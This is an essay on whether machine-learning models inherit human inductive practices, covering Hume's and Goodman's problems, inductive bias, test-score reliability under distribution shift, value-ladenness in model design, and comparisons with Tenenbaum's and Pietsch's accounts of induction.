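# Human induction and machine learning: whether learned models inherit the inductive practices of the people who build them

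## What is induction, and what does a learning algorithm do?

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, a doctor who has seen a drug lower blood pressure in several hundred patients expects it to do the same in the next. The conclusion can be false even when every premise is true, whereas in deduction true premises guarantee the conclusion.

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that get their rules from data rather than from a programmer. A learning algorithm takes data and returns a trained model, which is a fixed rule that maps new inputs to predictions. For instance, a team might feed in several thousand photographs of skin, each with a doctor's diagnosis attached, and get back a rule that assigns diagnoses to photographs. The team wants the rule for photographs that no doctor has looked at yet, so the inference goes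 from observed cases to unobserved ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accordingly calls machine learning "in essence, automated induction".

However, people still choose the data, the candidate rules and the test, and when a model passes the test, they conclude that it will work elsewhere. Two philosophical problems older than machine learning bear on how much of their own way of reasoning ends up in the model and whether they are entitled to that conclusion.

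### Hume's problem

David Hume wrote the best-known short statement of the older problem of induction in 1748. He asked how a person gets from "bread that looks like this has nourished me" to "the next loaf that looks like this will nourish me". The step seems to need a further premise, which this report calls the uniformity assumption, roughly that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in the respects that matter. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume allowed for two kinds of argument that might support this assumption, but thought both fail.

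One kind is proof by logic alone. Such a proof shows that denying the conclusion is contradictory, but we can suppose without contradiction that nature changes its course. Hume's example is a substance that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. The idea is coherent, so no proof can exclude it.

The other kind is argument from experience, which Hume describes as "going in a circle". The uniformity assumption has served people well so far, but concluding that it will continue to do so means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, which is the step that needed support.

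The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction* breaks Hume's argument into numbered premises, and philosophers have rejected different ones. Kant rejected the premise that reasoning without experience can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny. Others reject the premise that an inference needs a chain of argument behind it to be justified. Philosophers also disagree about what Hume meant. On one reading, he was describing how the mind works, not judging whether induction is reasonable. He did not advise anyone to stop using induction, which he attributed to custom, a natural instinct that leads people to expect what has regularly happened before. If he was right, people can pass on to a machine a habit with a good record, but no proof that the habit is justified.

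### Goodman's riddle

Hume also noticed that the habit is selective. Eggs look very much alike, he remarked, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this selectivity into a separate problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that someone who grants the uniformity assumption still cannot predict anything.

His example uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and observed before some future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit every observation so far, but the first implies that emeralds first dug up in 2101 will be green, and the second that they will be blue. Insisting that the future will resemble the past does not help, because it would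 do so either way, in greenness or in grueness.

Goodman answered the common objection that "grue" is a trick word because its definition, unlike that of "green", mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are observed before 2100 and are blue, and to things that are not observed before then and are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so the definition of "green" would mention the date. Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it in predictions many times and have never used "grue". Whether or not this justifies the preference, it makes the choice between the two generalisations depend on a history of human practice, which a machine lacks unless it gets one from somewhere.

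Philosophers use the term underdetermination for any situation in which several incompatible rules fit all the available data. *Machine learning and the foundations of inductive inference* (1993) treats this as a more fundamental problem for machine learning than Hume's. Hume's sceptic asks whether observations that confirm a given rule justify accepting it. A learning algorithm has to choose one rule from a huge number of possible rules, many of which the data confirm to some degree.

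### From examples to a trained model

The most familiar form of machine learning, supervised learning, goes as follows. The builders collect labelled examples, that is, pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ in which $x_i$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y_i$ is the correct answer for it, such as a diagnosis. They fix a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of candidate rules from which the algorithm selects. Then the algorithm looks for the rule with the lowest average error on the examples:

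$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures error. In the simplest case, it is 0 when the rule's answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula is the standard starting point, though practical systems modify it in many ways, and a search over a large class may find only an approximate minimum.

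The effect of $\mathcal{H}$ is easiest to see in a case small enough to count. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as inputs and outputs, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as hours on a clock do after 12. The learner is given three examples: input 4 has output 4, 8 has 8, and 11 has 11. It must then predict the output for 0.

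Nearly everyone says 0, on the strength of the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But consider

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

The product on the right is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so $f_2$ also fits the examples perfectly. At input 0, $f_2$ gives 9.

If we run empirical risk minimisation over the class of all straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, which has 361 members, only $f_1$ fits all three examples, and the prediction is 0. If the class contains all polynomials up to the third degree, it has 130,321 members. Nineteen of these fit perfectly, since we can add any multiple of that product to $x$, and between them they give every possible answer at 0. All nineteen score equally under the formula, so the prediction depends on how the algorithm breaks the tie. If the class contains only the polynomials that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$, it again has 361 members, but only $f_2$ fits, and the prediction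 is 9.

The examples and the formula were the same throughout. Statistical learning theory gives a reason to prefer small classes, because a rule from a small class will probably do about as well on fresh data as it did in training. That does not help here, because there are as many odd cubics as lines. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that picking the odd cubics can feel like cheating, since they constructed that class with the three examples in view. A class tailored to the data earns no credit for fitting them, but a person could have chosen the same class beforehand, and the three examples would still have been consistent with it. They conclude that without the intuitive preference for lines, the two cases are formally symmetric. This is an arithmetic version of Goodman's riddle.

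A perfect score on the training examples is therefore weak evidence about new cases. So builders keep some labelled data out of training. They run the finished model on this held-out test set and count its mistakes to estimate how often it errs on cases it did not learn from. If the count is low enough, they use the model on inputs for which nobody has the answers.

### Inductive bias

Something other than the examples, then, has to favour one rule over another. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose, for example, that a learner has to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous using three yes-or-no features: red cap, white gills, and ring on the stem. There are eight possible kinds of mushroom, and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for sorting them. The learner starts with all 256 rules and rejects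 one only when an example contradicts it. After it has seen five of the eight kinds, eight rules are left. For any kind it has not seen, four of these rules classify it as edible and four as poisonous, because each rule has a counterpart that differs only on that kind. The learner therefore has no basis for classifying the kinds it has not seen. As Mitchell put it, in a passage that *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020) reprints, it does no better than a program that stores its examples and looks them up.

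Mitchell called the missing ingredient bias. He defined it, in words quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. It is now usually called inductive bias, and it includes the choice of hypothesis class and any preference among the rules within that class, such as a penalty on complicated rules. It can also come from the layout of a neural network, a model made of many simple units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so it has a built-in tendency to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

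This use of "bias" has little to do with prejudice. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) distinguish biases that are errors about the world, biases that treat groups of people unequally, and biases that depart from some ideal of reasoning. They count Mitchell's kind as unequal treatment too, but of theories and data points, and consider it unavoidable for anyone who wants conclusions that go beyond the data. They also caution that, although a system needs some asymmetry, the wrong one will lead it astray. The class of odd cubics is as much a bias as the class of lines. Mitchell's argument shows that a learner must have an inductive bias but doesn't establish which one it should have.

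In his notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes it as a fairly strong result that blank slates do not learn, whether they are machines, babies or scientists. He finds the point at least implicit in Hume. Later mathematicians stated it more precisely in the no-free-lunch theorems.

### What a test score supports

Suppose now that the skin classifier gets 920 out of 1,000 held-out photographs right. How good is it? The observed accuracy is 92%, but another thousand photographs would have given a slightly different figure. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the figure is likely to be. If $p$ is the true accuracy, $\hat{p}$ the observed accuracy and $n$ the number of test cases, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

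$$P\big(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2000}} \approx 0.043.$$

So with 95% confidence the true accuracy lies within about 4.3 percentage points of 92%, between 87.7% and 96.3%. "With 95% confidence" means that if the builders repeated the test many times with fresh photographs, intervals of this width would contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The result holds however the model works and however the builders arrived at it, provided that they fixed the model before they looked at the test cases.

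The cases must also be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes separately from one unchanging source. If the thousand photographs show only fifty patients, with twenty pictures each, and the model tends to get a patient's pictures all right or all wrong, the builders have something closer to fifty cases than to a thousand, and the margin grows to about 19 points.

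The requirement of one unchanging source matters more here. Suppose the photographs came from a clinic where 90% of pictures are close-ups through a special lens and 10% are phone snapshots, and the model is right on 98% of the close-ups but only 38% of the snapshots. Its overall accuracy is then 92%, as the builders found. If a pharmacy chain puts the same model into an app where half the pictures are snapshots, its accuracy falls to 68%. If all of them are snapshots, it falls to 38%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, because $p$ in the formula is the accuracy on cases from the clinic. A bigger test there would not have helped, since a million photographs would have shrunk the margin to about 0.14 points but still measured accuracy at the clinic rather than in the app.

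A distribution shift occurs when the cases a model is used on come from a different source than its training and test data, and researchers have measured its effect on many real models. The i.i.d. condition is in effect the uniformity assumption stated mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about exchangeability, a closely related condition that holds when the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. Given the i.i.d. condition, the step from a thousand cases to the next one is mathematical. Whether the condition holds between the clinic and the pharmacy is a factual question on which the test score is no evidence, so people have to judge it by an induction of their own.

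### Three meanings of "inherit"

To say that a trained model inherits human induction could mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Inheritance could mean that the builders supply the model's assumptions. Someone chose straight lines over odd cubics, and the prediction of 0 followed from that choice and the data. Whether the same holds for large modern systems, whose hypothesis classes are enormous, depends on where their inductive bias comes from.

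It could also mean that the model makes the same kind of inference as a person. People disagree even about which step is inductive. *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) argues that induction happens only after a rule has been fitted to examples, when someone extends the rule to the general population. The common view is that the fitting itself is induction.

Or it could mean that when several rules fit the data equally well, training produces the one people would have picked. Experimenters can check this without settling what kind of inference the model makes.

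A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. If a builder chose the odd cubics on a whim, every assumption in the model would come from the builder, but the model would still output 9 where almost anyone else would say 0. An algorithm might also arrive at $f_1$ through an accident of its tie-breaking that no builder intended or knew about. It would then output 0, as most people would, without having taken that preference from them.

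## Which of a model's assumptions come from the people who build it?

Suppose a hospital buys the skin classifier that got 92% of a clinic's photographs right. The model infers a diagnosis for each new picture from its training photographs, and the hospital infers that its own pictures will resemble the clinic's. Spelda and Stritecky's *Human Induction in Machine Learning* (2021) treats these inferences as two tiers of one procedure, and argues that the model's inference carries over to new places only if the human one is correct.

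### Two tiers and a contract

Their argument starts with two definitions from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. In both, someone has observed that r% of the Fs so far have been Gs. An inductive prediction is the conclusion that the next F will be a G, with a probability of about r%. An inductive generalisation is the conclusion that, very probably, about r% of all Fs are Gs.

Spelda and Stritecky apply these definitions twice. In the second-tier inference, the Fs are photographs and the Gs are the photographs that the model classifies correctly. A score of 920 out of 1,000 on the held-out test set makes r 92, and the generalisation is that the model would classify about 92% of all photographs correctly. (The model only classifies photographs and people calculate r, but Spelda and Stritecky attribute both steps to the machine.) In the first-tier inference, the Fs are places where people might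 use the model, and the Gs are the places that resemble the test. If a company has installed the classifier in ten clinics and eight of them resembled the test, it can predict with a probability of about 80% that the next clinic will too, or generalise that about 80% of all clinics will.

Their Proposition 1 connects the tiers. The model's 92% holds on targets beyond the test set only if r at the first tier also holds.

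Spelda and Stritecky describe the arrangement between people and a model as a contract, which takes effect when the model passes its held-out test and people start to rely on it. They call the contract fragile because it rests entirely on that one test, since nobody derived the model's accuracy in advance, and because it covers new cases only as long as they resemble the test set.

They also think statistics cannot establish that the contract is reliable, because people can support the i.i.d. condition, or exchangeability, only by a further induction. They therefore give up on showing that it is reliable and defend it only as the best choice given the record so far.

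### Does Proposition 1 follow?

As worded, the proposition is too strong. Suppose the classifier is right on 92% of close-ups and 92% of phone snapshots. Its accuracy would still be 92% at a pharmacy that received only snapshots, even though the pharmacy's pictures would be very different from the clinic's. Defining resemblance as whatever keeps the accuracy the same would rescue the proposition, but would reduce it to the near-tautology that accuracy carries over wherever the things it depends on carry over. Spelda and Stritecky lean toward this definition when they require only that new data be "sufficiently like" the old.

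Another problem is that r, at the first tier, is a frequency across many places. Suppose the share of clinics that resemble the test falls from 80% to 30%, but the next clinic is among the 30%. The model remains accurate there even though the company's generalisation about clinics has failed. The frequency matters only if the proposition is about most or all targets.

The bigger difficulty is that "hold" could mean either that the human inference has a true conclusion or that someone has good reason to draw that conclusion. The accuracy in the pharmacy depends on the model and the photographs, and it would be the same if nobody had considered resemblance. A good first-tier inference doesn't change that accuracy, but it does affect whether anyone is entitled to expect 92% before checking.

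This leaves a weaker claim, that anyone who relies on a test score in a new place needs some reason to think the place resembles the test conditions in the ways that affect the model's errors. The pharmacy could label 500 of its own snapshots and measure the accuracy directly, so it would not need to infer from the clinic to the pharmacy. Someone would still have to infer from this month's snapshots to next month's, though that inference is smaller and easier to defend. The person who makes it need not have built the model. A pharmacist who installs the app makes a first-tier inference about software that strangers wrote.

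Builders make first-tier inferences of their own when they choose how to train. Empirical risk minimisation treats every example as a draw from the same source, so Spelda and Stritecky think it supports only an inductive prediction about one more target just like the last. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an alternative, invariant risk minimisation. The builders collect data from several sources, such as pictures of the same kinds of object against different backgrounds, and the algorithm looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. It discards a feature that predicts well against one background and badly against another.

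Builders who use this method still make an assumption, but it is now an inductive generalisation about their data sources. They assume that relations which held across the sources they collected will also hold in sources they did not collect. If all the clinics in the training data happened to use the same make of camera, a quirk of that camera could pass for a stable feature of skin disease. Spelda and Stritecky make the general point that the method fails when the training data leave out settings that differ radically from the rest.

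### Where judgment enters

People who build a model make many smaller decisions besides choosing a training method. For example, *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) describes in some detail the design of a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes.

The builders first had to turn a practical need into a problem that a learning algorithm could solve. They chose to map a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image to one of ten labels, 0 to 9. This framing assumes that something else has already cut the zip code into separate digits. It also leaves no label for a letter or a smudge.

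They used digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Handwriting from one city's mail stood in for handwriting in general, and the team reported that some later errors came from writing styles missing from the training set. Someone also had to label each digit, and where one could have been a 4 or a 9, the labeller's reading became the correct answer.

The team chose a convolutional network because they reasoned that if a detector for a small feature, such as the end of a stroke, is useful in one part of an image, it is probably useful in other parts too. This choice removed many candidate rules from the hypothesis class before training began and reduced the number of adjustable connections. The team cited statistical learning theory as a reason to expect a smaller class to give better results on new digits.

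The team chose the objective for mathematical convenience, and nothing they knew about handwriting required it. A post office cares how many digits the machine gets wrong. But the team trained the network by gradient descent, which adjusts the connections in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. A tiny adjustment usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the count can't be used to choose a direction. The team instead minimised the average squared difference between actual and desired outputs.

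Whoever evaluates a model has to decide what counts as a good result. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer. The first reports "no cancer" every time and is 95% accurate. The second finds 45 of the 50 cases but raises 100 false alarms, so it is only 89.5% accurate. Given the same test results, evaluators who rank models by accuracy will prefer the first, while those who rank them by sensitivity, the share of real cases found, will prefer the second.

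People made all of these decisions, but they did not always hold a matching belief. LeCun's team could say why they used convolution. But Sterkenburg notes that today's networks have far more adjustable connections than the classical theory recommends, and that their inductive bias seems to come partly from the training procedure. Nobody yet has a full theoretical account of why such networks do so well on new cases. When builders choose a procedure because it works, they also get its bias toward some rules over others. They may be unable to describe that bias, and it comes from them only in the sense that they picked the procedure.

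The people who build a model do not always make the early decisions. Andrews (2025) points out in *The Immortal Science of ML* that modellers often receive datasets that other people assembled. By then, someone else has already decided what the data represent.

### Is machine learning free of theory?

Some philosophers accept that people make all these choices but deny that the choices amount to a theory of the subject. Srećković, Berber and Filipović (2022), whom Andrews quotes, call machine learning "theory-agnostic". On their account, a traditional statistician uses data to test assumptions about what causes what, while a machine-learning modeller assumes nothing beforehand about the mechanism behind a phenomenon and aims only to predict new observations. They conclude that the resulting models predict phenomena without explaining them.

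The philosopher Florian Boge compares machine learning with computer simulation. To simulate a galaxy, researchers start with a conception of galaxies and calculate what data to expect. In deep learning, he argues, they start with a conception of the data. He thinks the trained model is too conceptually poor to provide an understanding of mechanisms, and that science may change profoundly as a result. Mieke Boon agrees that nobody needs to supply the learning process with a theory, mechanism or law. But she thinks machine learning cannot replace science and does not compete with it, because we learn nothing meaningful about the world from opaque models of data.

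An example from genomics supports them up to a point. Ratti (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, describes programs that locate transcription start sites, the places in DNA where a cell begins to copy a gene. Biologists know, for example, that a characteristic sequence called a TATA box often lies about 25 letters upstream of these sites. Yet builders can train a model to find start sites without using any such knowledge, given only sequences labelled by whether they contain one. In 2002 Thomas Down and Tim Hubbard built such a model and remarked that what it had learned agreed with the known biology, which they had not put into it.

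Andrews replies that induction always needs conceptual resources beyond the observations, and that machine learning is a kind of induction. So either philosophers have misunderstood induction for centuries, or machine learning needs theory too. Andrews takes the second option, partly because researchers who think their methods are theory-free stop examining the assumptions they have made.

Two case studies support this claim about practice. The successful one is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its builders used biological knowledge at every stage. They gave the network sets of related sequences from different organisms, because two distant positions in a protein that tend to vary together may well touch in the folded molecule. They also supplied atomic maps of similar proteins. They framed the task as finding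 a graph in three-dimensional space whose edges join amino acids that lie close together, and designed the network for this. The training objective gave extra weight to the orientation of each amino acid, and in a later phase penalised shapes that broke the known geometry of the bonds between amino acids. Finally, a public contest, CASP14, measured the predictions against structures that laboratories had determined by experiment.

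The other case comes from single-cell transcriptomics, in which researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. They commonly compress the data to a few dozen dimensions with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE or UMAP, and read the resulting coloured plot as a map of cell types. Advocates have recommended this workflow because it is driven by data and requires relatively little human input. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021. In one test, they used UMAP to flatten a shape whose structure they already knew into two dimensions. Nobody could have recovered the original shape from the plot, which also showed groupings that the original did not have. Across a series of tests, they found that the workflow distorted distances as well as local and global structure. They recommended that researchers decide beforehand which features they are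 looking for and state which measure of similarity they are assuming.

The contrast is striking, but Andrews chose the two cases, and they differ in more than their use of theory. AlphaFold's builders had many known protein structures to train on and to check their predictions against. Transcriptomics researchers usually have no correct answer to compare a plot with. This difference in feedback could explain much of the difference in success. The cases show that a method full of theory can work very well and that a supposedly theory-free one can mislead its users, but not that adding theory generally improves a model.

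The argument from induction has a gap too. Mitchell's mushroom example showed that a learner needs some inductive bias, but this could be a general preference for simple rules, which is not a theory about mushrooms. Andrews can call it a theory only by using the word very broadly, to include any prior conception of the subject. Srećković and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for assumptions about mechanism. Given these different definitions, both sides can be right about the start-site program. Down and Hubbard did not have to supply a mechanism, but someone had to supply the category "transcription start site" and the labels, and decide which sequences to include. Down and Hubbard left out everything from human chromosome 22, for instance, and did not explain why.

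Boge's version is harder to reconcile with the cases, because he denies that modellers begin with a conception of the thing they are studying, and AlphaFold's builders plainly had one. Andrews still agrees with Boge and Boon on much, including that researchers need theory to learn anything new about nature from data. They disagree about whether machine learning is normally theory-free. Andrews thinks theory-free machine learning is "either a strawman or a failure case".

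### Do the builders pass on their values?

If the data don't determine which rule a model should learn, perhaps the builders' moral and political values help determine it. Johnson (2024) argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that they must. She sets aside prejudiced engineers and data that record past injustice, and asks whether the inference itself could be free of values even in principle.

Johnson starts from underdetermination and calls the assumptions that people use to overcome it canons of inductive inference. A defender of neutrality can reply that some canons are purely epistemic, meaning that they help people find the truth without favoring anyone's interests. The usual examples are accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed. Johnson answers with the philosopher Helen Longino's argument that epistemic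 canons can't be cleanly separated from the rest.

People's justifications for their canons can be political. Longino pointed out that if accepted theories have ignored gender, preferring theories consistent with them helps to keep gender out of sight, and a feminist scientist may have a political reason to value novelty instead. Someone content with things as they are will prefer consistency, and that preference is also political, although it sounds neutral.

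Johnson also argues that a canon can have social content built into it. Her example is a sleeping drug that was approved after trials that didn't account for metabolic differences between men and women. As a result, women took doses that were too high. The researchers had kept their analysis simple by treating male metabolism as the standard, so in this case simplicity depended on a social assumption.

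She adds a separate argument from inductive risk, the risk of drawing a false conclusion. The amount of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. A program that detects people in images can be fairly inaccurate if it only switches on an office light, but not if it steers a car.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, finds the same dependence inside training, where modellers often assign costs to different errors. To see how this works, suppose that a model gives a patient a probability $p$ of having cancer. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed cancer. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The alarm is therefore the cheaper option when

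$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

A model should flag a scan when the probability of cancer is above 50% if a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, or above 5% if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad. No number of scans can determine that ratio, and a modeller who treats the two errors alike has in effect set it to 1.

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to an earlier form of this argument that scientists should report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. A doctor vaccinating a child and a vet vaccinating a monkey can then use the same estimate of a vaccine's safety but set different thresholds. A hospital could likewise set its own threshold for the cancer model's estimates. Karaca, following several other philosophers, answers that the probabilities depend on modelling choices that already carry risks of error. This seems right for a model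 that cannot fit every patient well, because the training objective then affects which patients get the poor estimates. Still, Jeffrey's approach would let the hospital openly make at least one value judgment that the builders might otherwise have made for it.

Sterkenburg accepts that machine-learning algorithms involve value-laden choices, but thinks Johnson moves too quickly from underdetermination to values. He divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and an inductive bias suited to the domain. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, is a general rule with a mathematical justification. On i.i.d. data, with a small enough hypothesis class and enough examples, it will probably select a hypothesis nearly as accurate as the best in the class. An engineer can appeal to this theorem regardless of the project's politics.

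A model's inductive bias often expresses a factual belief. Sterkenburg adapts an example from the philosopher John Norton, in which a chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples do. The chemist's inference relies on the principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. This principle is a factual claim about crystals, and it would be odd to call it a value. The belief about feature detectors behind LeCun's network is similarly factual.

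Johnson could respond that such beliefs also need support, that this support needs further support, and that where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right that no assumption about the unobserved has an ultimate justification, then political values cannot provide one either, since otherwise they would solve the problem of induction. Sterkenburg also replies that calling the stopping point a practical decision assumes a theory of justification in which designers actively make such decisions.

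Sterkenburg instead finds non-epistemic choices in the engineering. The digit reader's squared-error objective was one, and so was the way the team set the network's random starting values. Even the i.i.d. assumption is popular partly because of the mathematics it makes possible. He leaves open whether convenience counts as a value in the ethical and social sense that interests Johnson. He also concedes that his focus on the learning algorithm is narrow and that in practice nobody can neatly separate its design from the framing of the problem.

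His reply works best where a bias has a clear factual content. In the sleeping-drug case, the assumption that men and women metabolise the drug alike is also a factual claim, and it is false. Social attitudes may explain why the researchers never checked it, but evidence could have corrected it whatever their attitudes were. The relative weight given to a missed cancer is different, because evidence about what happens to patients can inform it but cannot determine it. Johnson's conclusion is therefore better supported by the argument from inductive risk than by the claim that epistemic and other canons are inseparable.

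The best-known test case is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias because black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk. The company that developed COMPAS replied that defendants in the same risk group reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Outside trivial cases, no model can satisfy both standards of fairness. Johnson reads the dispute as a new instance of old arguments about inductive risk and how to distinguish kinds of value.

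Ratti considers a dispute of this kind superficial. Both sides argue about canons of inference, such as which features and which measures of error to use, which suggests that the right combination would make the program acceptable. Ratti objects to the uniformity assumption itself. He considers it harmless in genomics, since new start sites can be expected to resemble old ones. In a court, it means estimating what a defendant will do from what similar people did in the past. The court could instead have asked whether the defendant regrets the crime, whether poverty led to it, or what plans the defendant has. Ratti argues that anyone who wants people to have an open future has a reason not to use machine learning here at all.

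The uniformity assumption implies less than the argument requires. Even if 40% of similar defendants reoffended, this defendant is not bound to do so and could still have a change of heart. Predictions based on regret or future plans also rely on induction. A judge who expects a remorseful defendant to stay out of trouble is relying on how remorseful people have behaved before, and a modeller could add remorse as a feature.

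Ratti is more persuasive when he says that the program replaces the question of what someone deserves with the question of what they will probably do. But that objection is to how people framed the problem, and it applies equally to a judge without software who sentences defendants purely on a hunch about whether they will reoffend.

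## Is machine learning the same kind of inference as human induction?

A judge who expects a defendant to reoffend and a program that gives the same defendant a high risk score are both using induction, but their methods can be very different. Comparing them requires an account of human induction precise enough to make predictions.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum developed such an account for a simple game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and judges how likely the program is to accept various others. Eight people played and rated 30 test numbers after each set of examples.

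After seeing only the number 16, people gave spread-out ratings. They thought 8 was more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87, but ruled out few numbers. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 1 if it was a power of two and near 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings dropped below one half about two or three places beyond the smallest and largest examples.

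The second result needs explaining, because "even numbers" fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 just as well, and so does "numbers below 80". Tenenbaum's explanation is the size principle. If the program accepts a set $h$ containing $|h|$ numbers, and the $n$ examples $X$ are random draws from that set, then

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

provided that all the examples belong to $h$, and zero otherwise. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. The four examples are therefore $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800, times as probable if the program accepts powers of two. After the first example the ratio was only about 8 to 1. If the program really accepted all even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence for four random draws to land on powers of two.

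The model then combines these odds with the prior, meaning how plausible each rule was before any examples. Tenenbaum's model contains 5,083 candidate rules: 5,050 ranges of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical properties, such as being odd, square or a multiple of ten. He gave half the prior probability to the mathematical rules and divided it equally among them, so "powers of two" and "even numbers" have the same prior and the odds stay at 4,800 to 1. To rate a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include it. The ratings are close to yes or no when one rule has most of the probability, and change more gradually when many rules remain plausible.

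The model accounted for about 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for a version that used only the smallest rule that fit the examples. The same approach worked for word learning. People who saw three dalmatians, each called a "blicket", applied the word only to dalmatians, but after one example they were much less sure how far it extended.

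The sample of eight players is small, but the list of rules is a more important limitation. "Powers of two except 4 and 32", a numerical analogue of "grue", has only four members, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by $(6/4)^4$, or about 5 to 1. The model never selects it because Tenenbaum left it off the list, which he based partly on which digits people find similar. So the model explains how people choose among the rules they take seriously, but the list of those rules comes from people. Tenenbaum also offers the model as an account of what the mind computes and leaves open how the brain does it, so a machine could match the account and work quite differently inside.

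An ordinary classifier need not follow the size principle. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both make zero mistakes on the four examples, so empirical risk minimisation doesn't favour either. But a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its builders usually train it to minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spreads its prediction evenly over the fifty even numbers incurs an error of $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ on each example, against $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for one that spreads it evenly over the six powers of two. Over four examples the gap is about 8.48, so the second model gives the examples a probability about $e^{8.48} \approx 4{,}800$ times as high. The training objective therefore contains the size principle exactly, though it doesn't contain Tenenbaum's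 list of rules.

### Mill's method in a language model

In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch claims a much closer likeness between machine learning and human induction, arguing that neural networks, including language models, use the logic of scientific experiments. He calls this logic variational induction because confidence grows with the variety of instances, rather than with their number as in enumerative induction.

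The main tool of variational induction is the method of difference, best known from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. An investigator compares two situations that are alike in every relevant respect but one. The circumstance that differs is a difference-maker if the outcome changes, and irrelevant, at least against that background, if the outcome stays the same. People use this method to find out which switch works which light in an unfamiliar room. They have to flip one switch at a time, because if they flip two and a lamp comes on, either could be responsible. Pietsch calls this requirement the homogeneity condition.

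In a language model, the circumstances are the tokens so far and the outcome is the next token. Pietsch starts with the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". Replacing "word" with "token" leaves the last word as "Hund", so that change is irrelevant. Replacing "German" with "French" changes the last word to "chien", and replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze", so both of those changes make a difference.

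Pietsch concedes that training does not line up pairs of sentences like this. He argues instead from the training error. A model that treats "German" and "French" alike must get at least one of the sentences wrong, and so must one that treats "dog" and "cat" alike. So given enough variation in the text, gradient descent should push the model toward the real difference-makers.

This establishes less than Pietsch wants. A program that stored the four sentences would make no errors on them either. He can answer that training keeps bringing in new text, on which a stored list would fail. But any learner that predicts new text well, including a Bayesian one like Tenenbaum's, must respond to the words that matter, whichever kind of induction it uses.

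Pietsch also cites how builders prepare their data as evidence against the enumerative reading. The team behind the early language model GPT-2 wanted text from as many domains as possible, and Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that deleting repeated sentences made training faster and the models better. However, an enumerative reasoner would also delete copies, because copying a patient's file does not add another observed patient.

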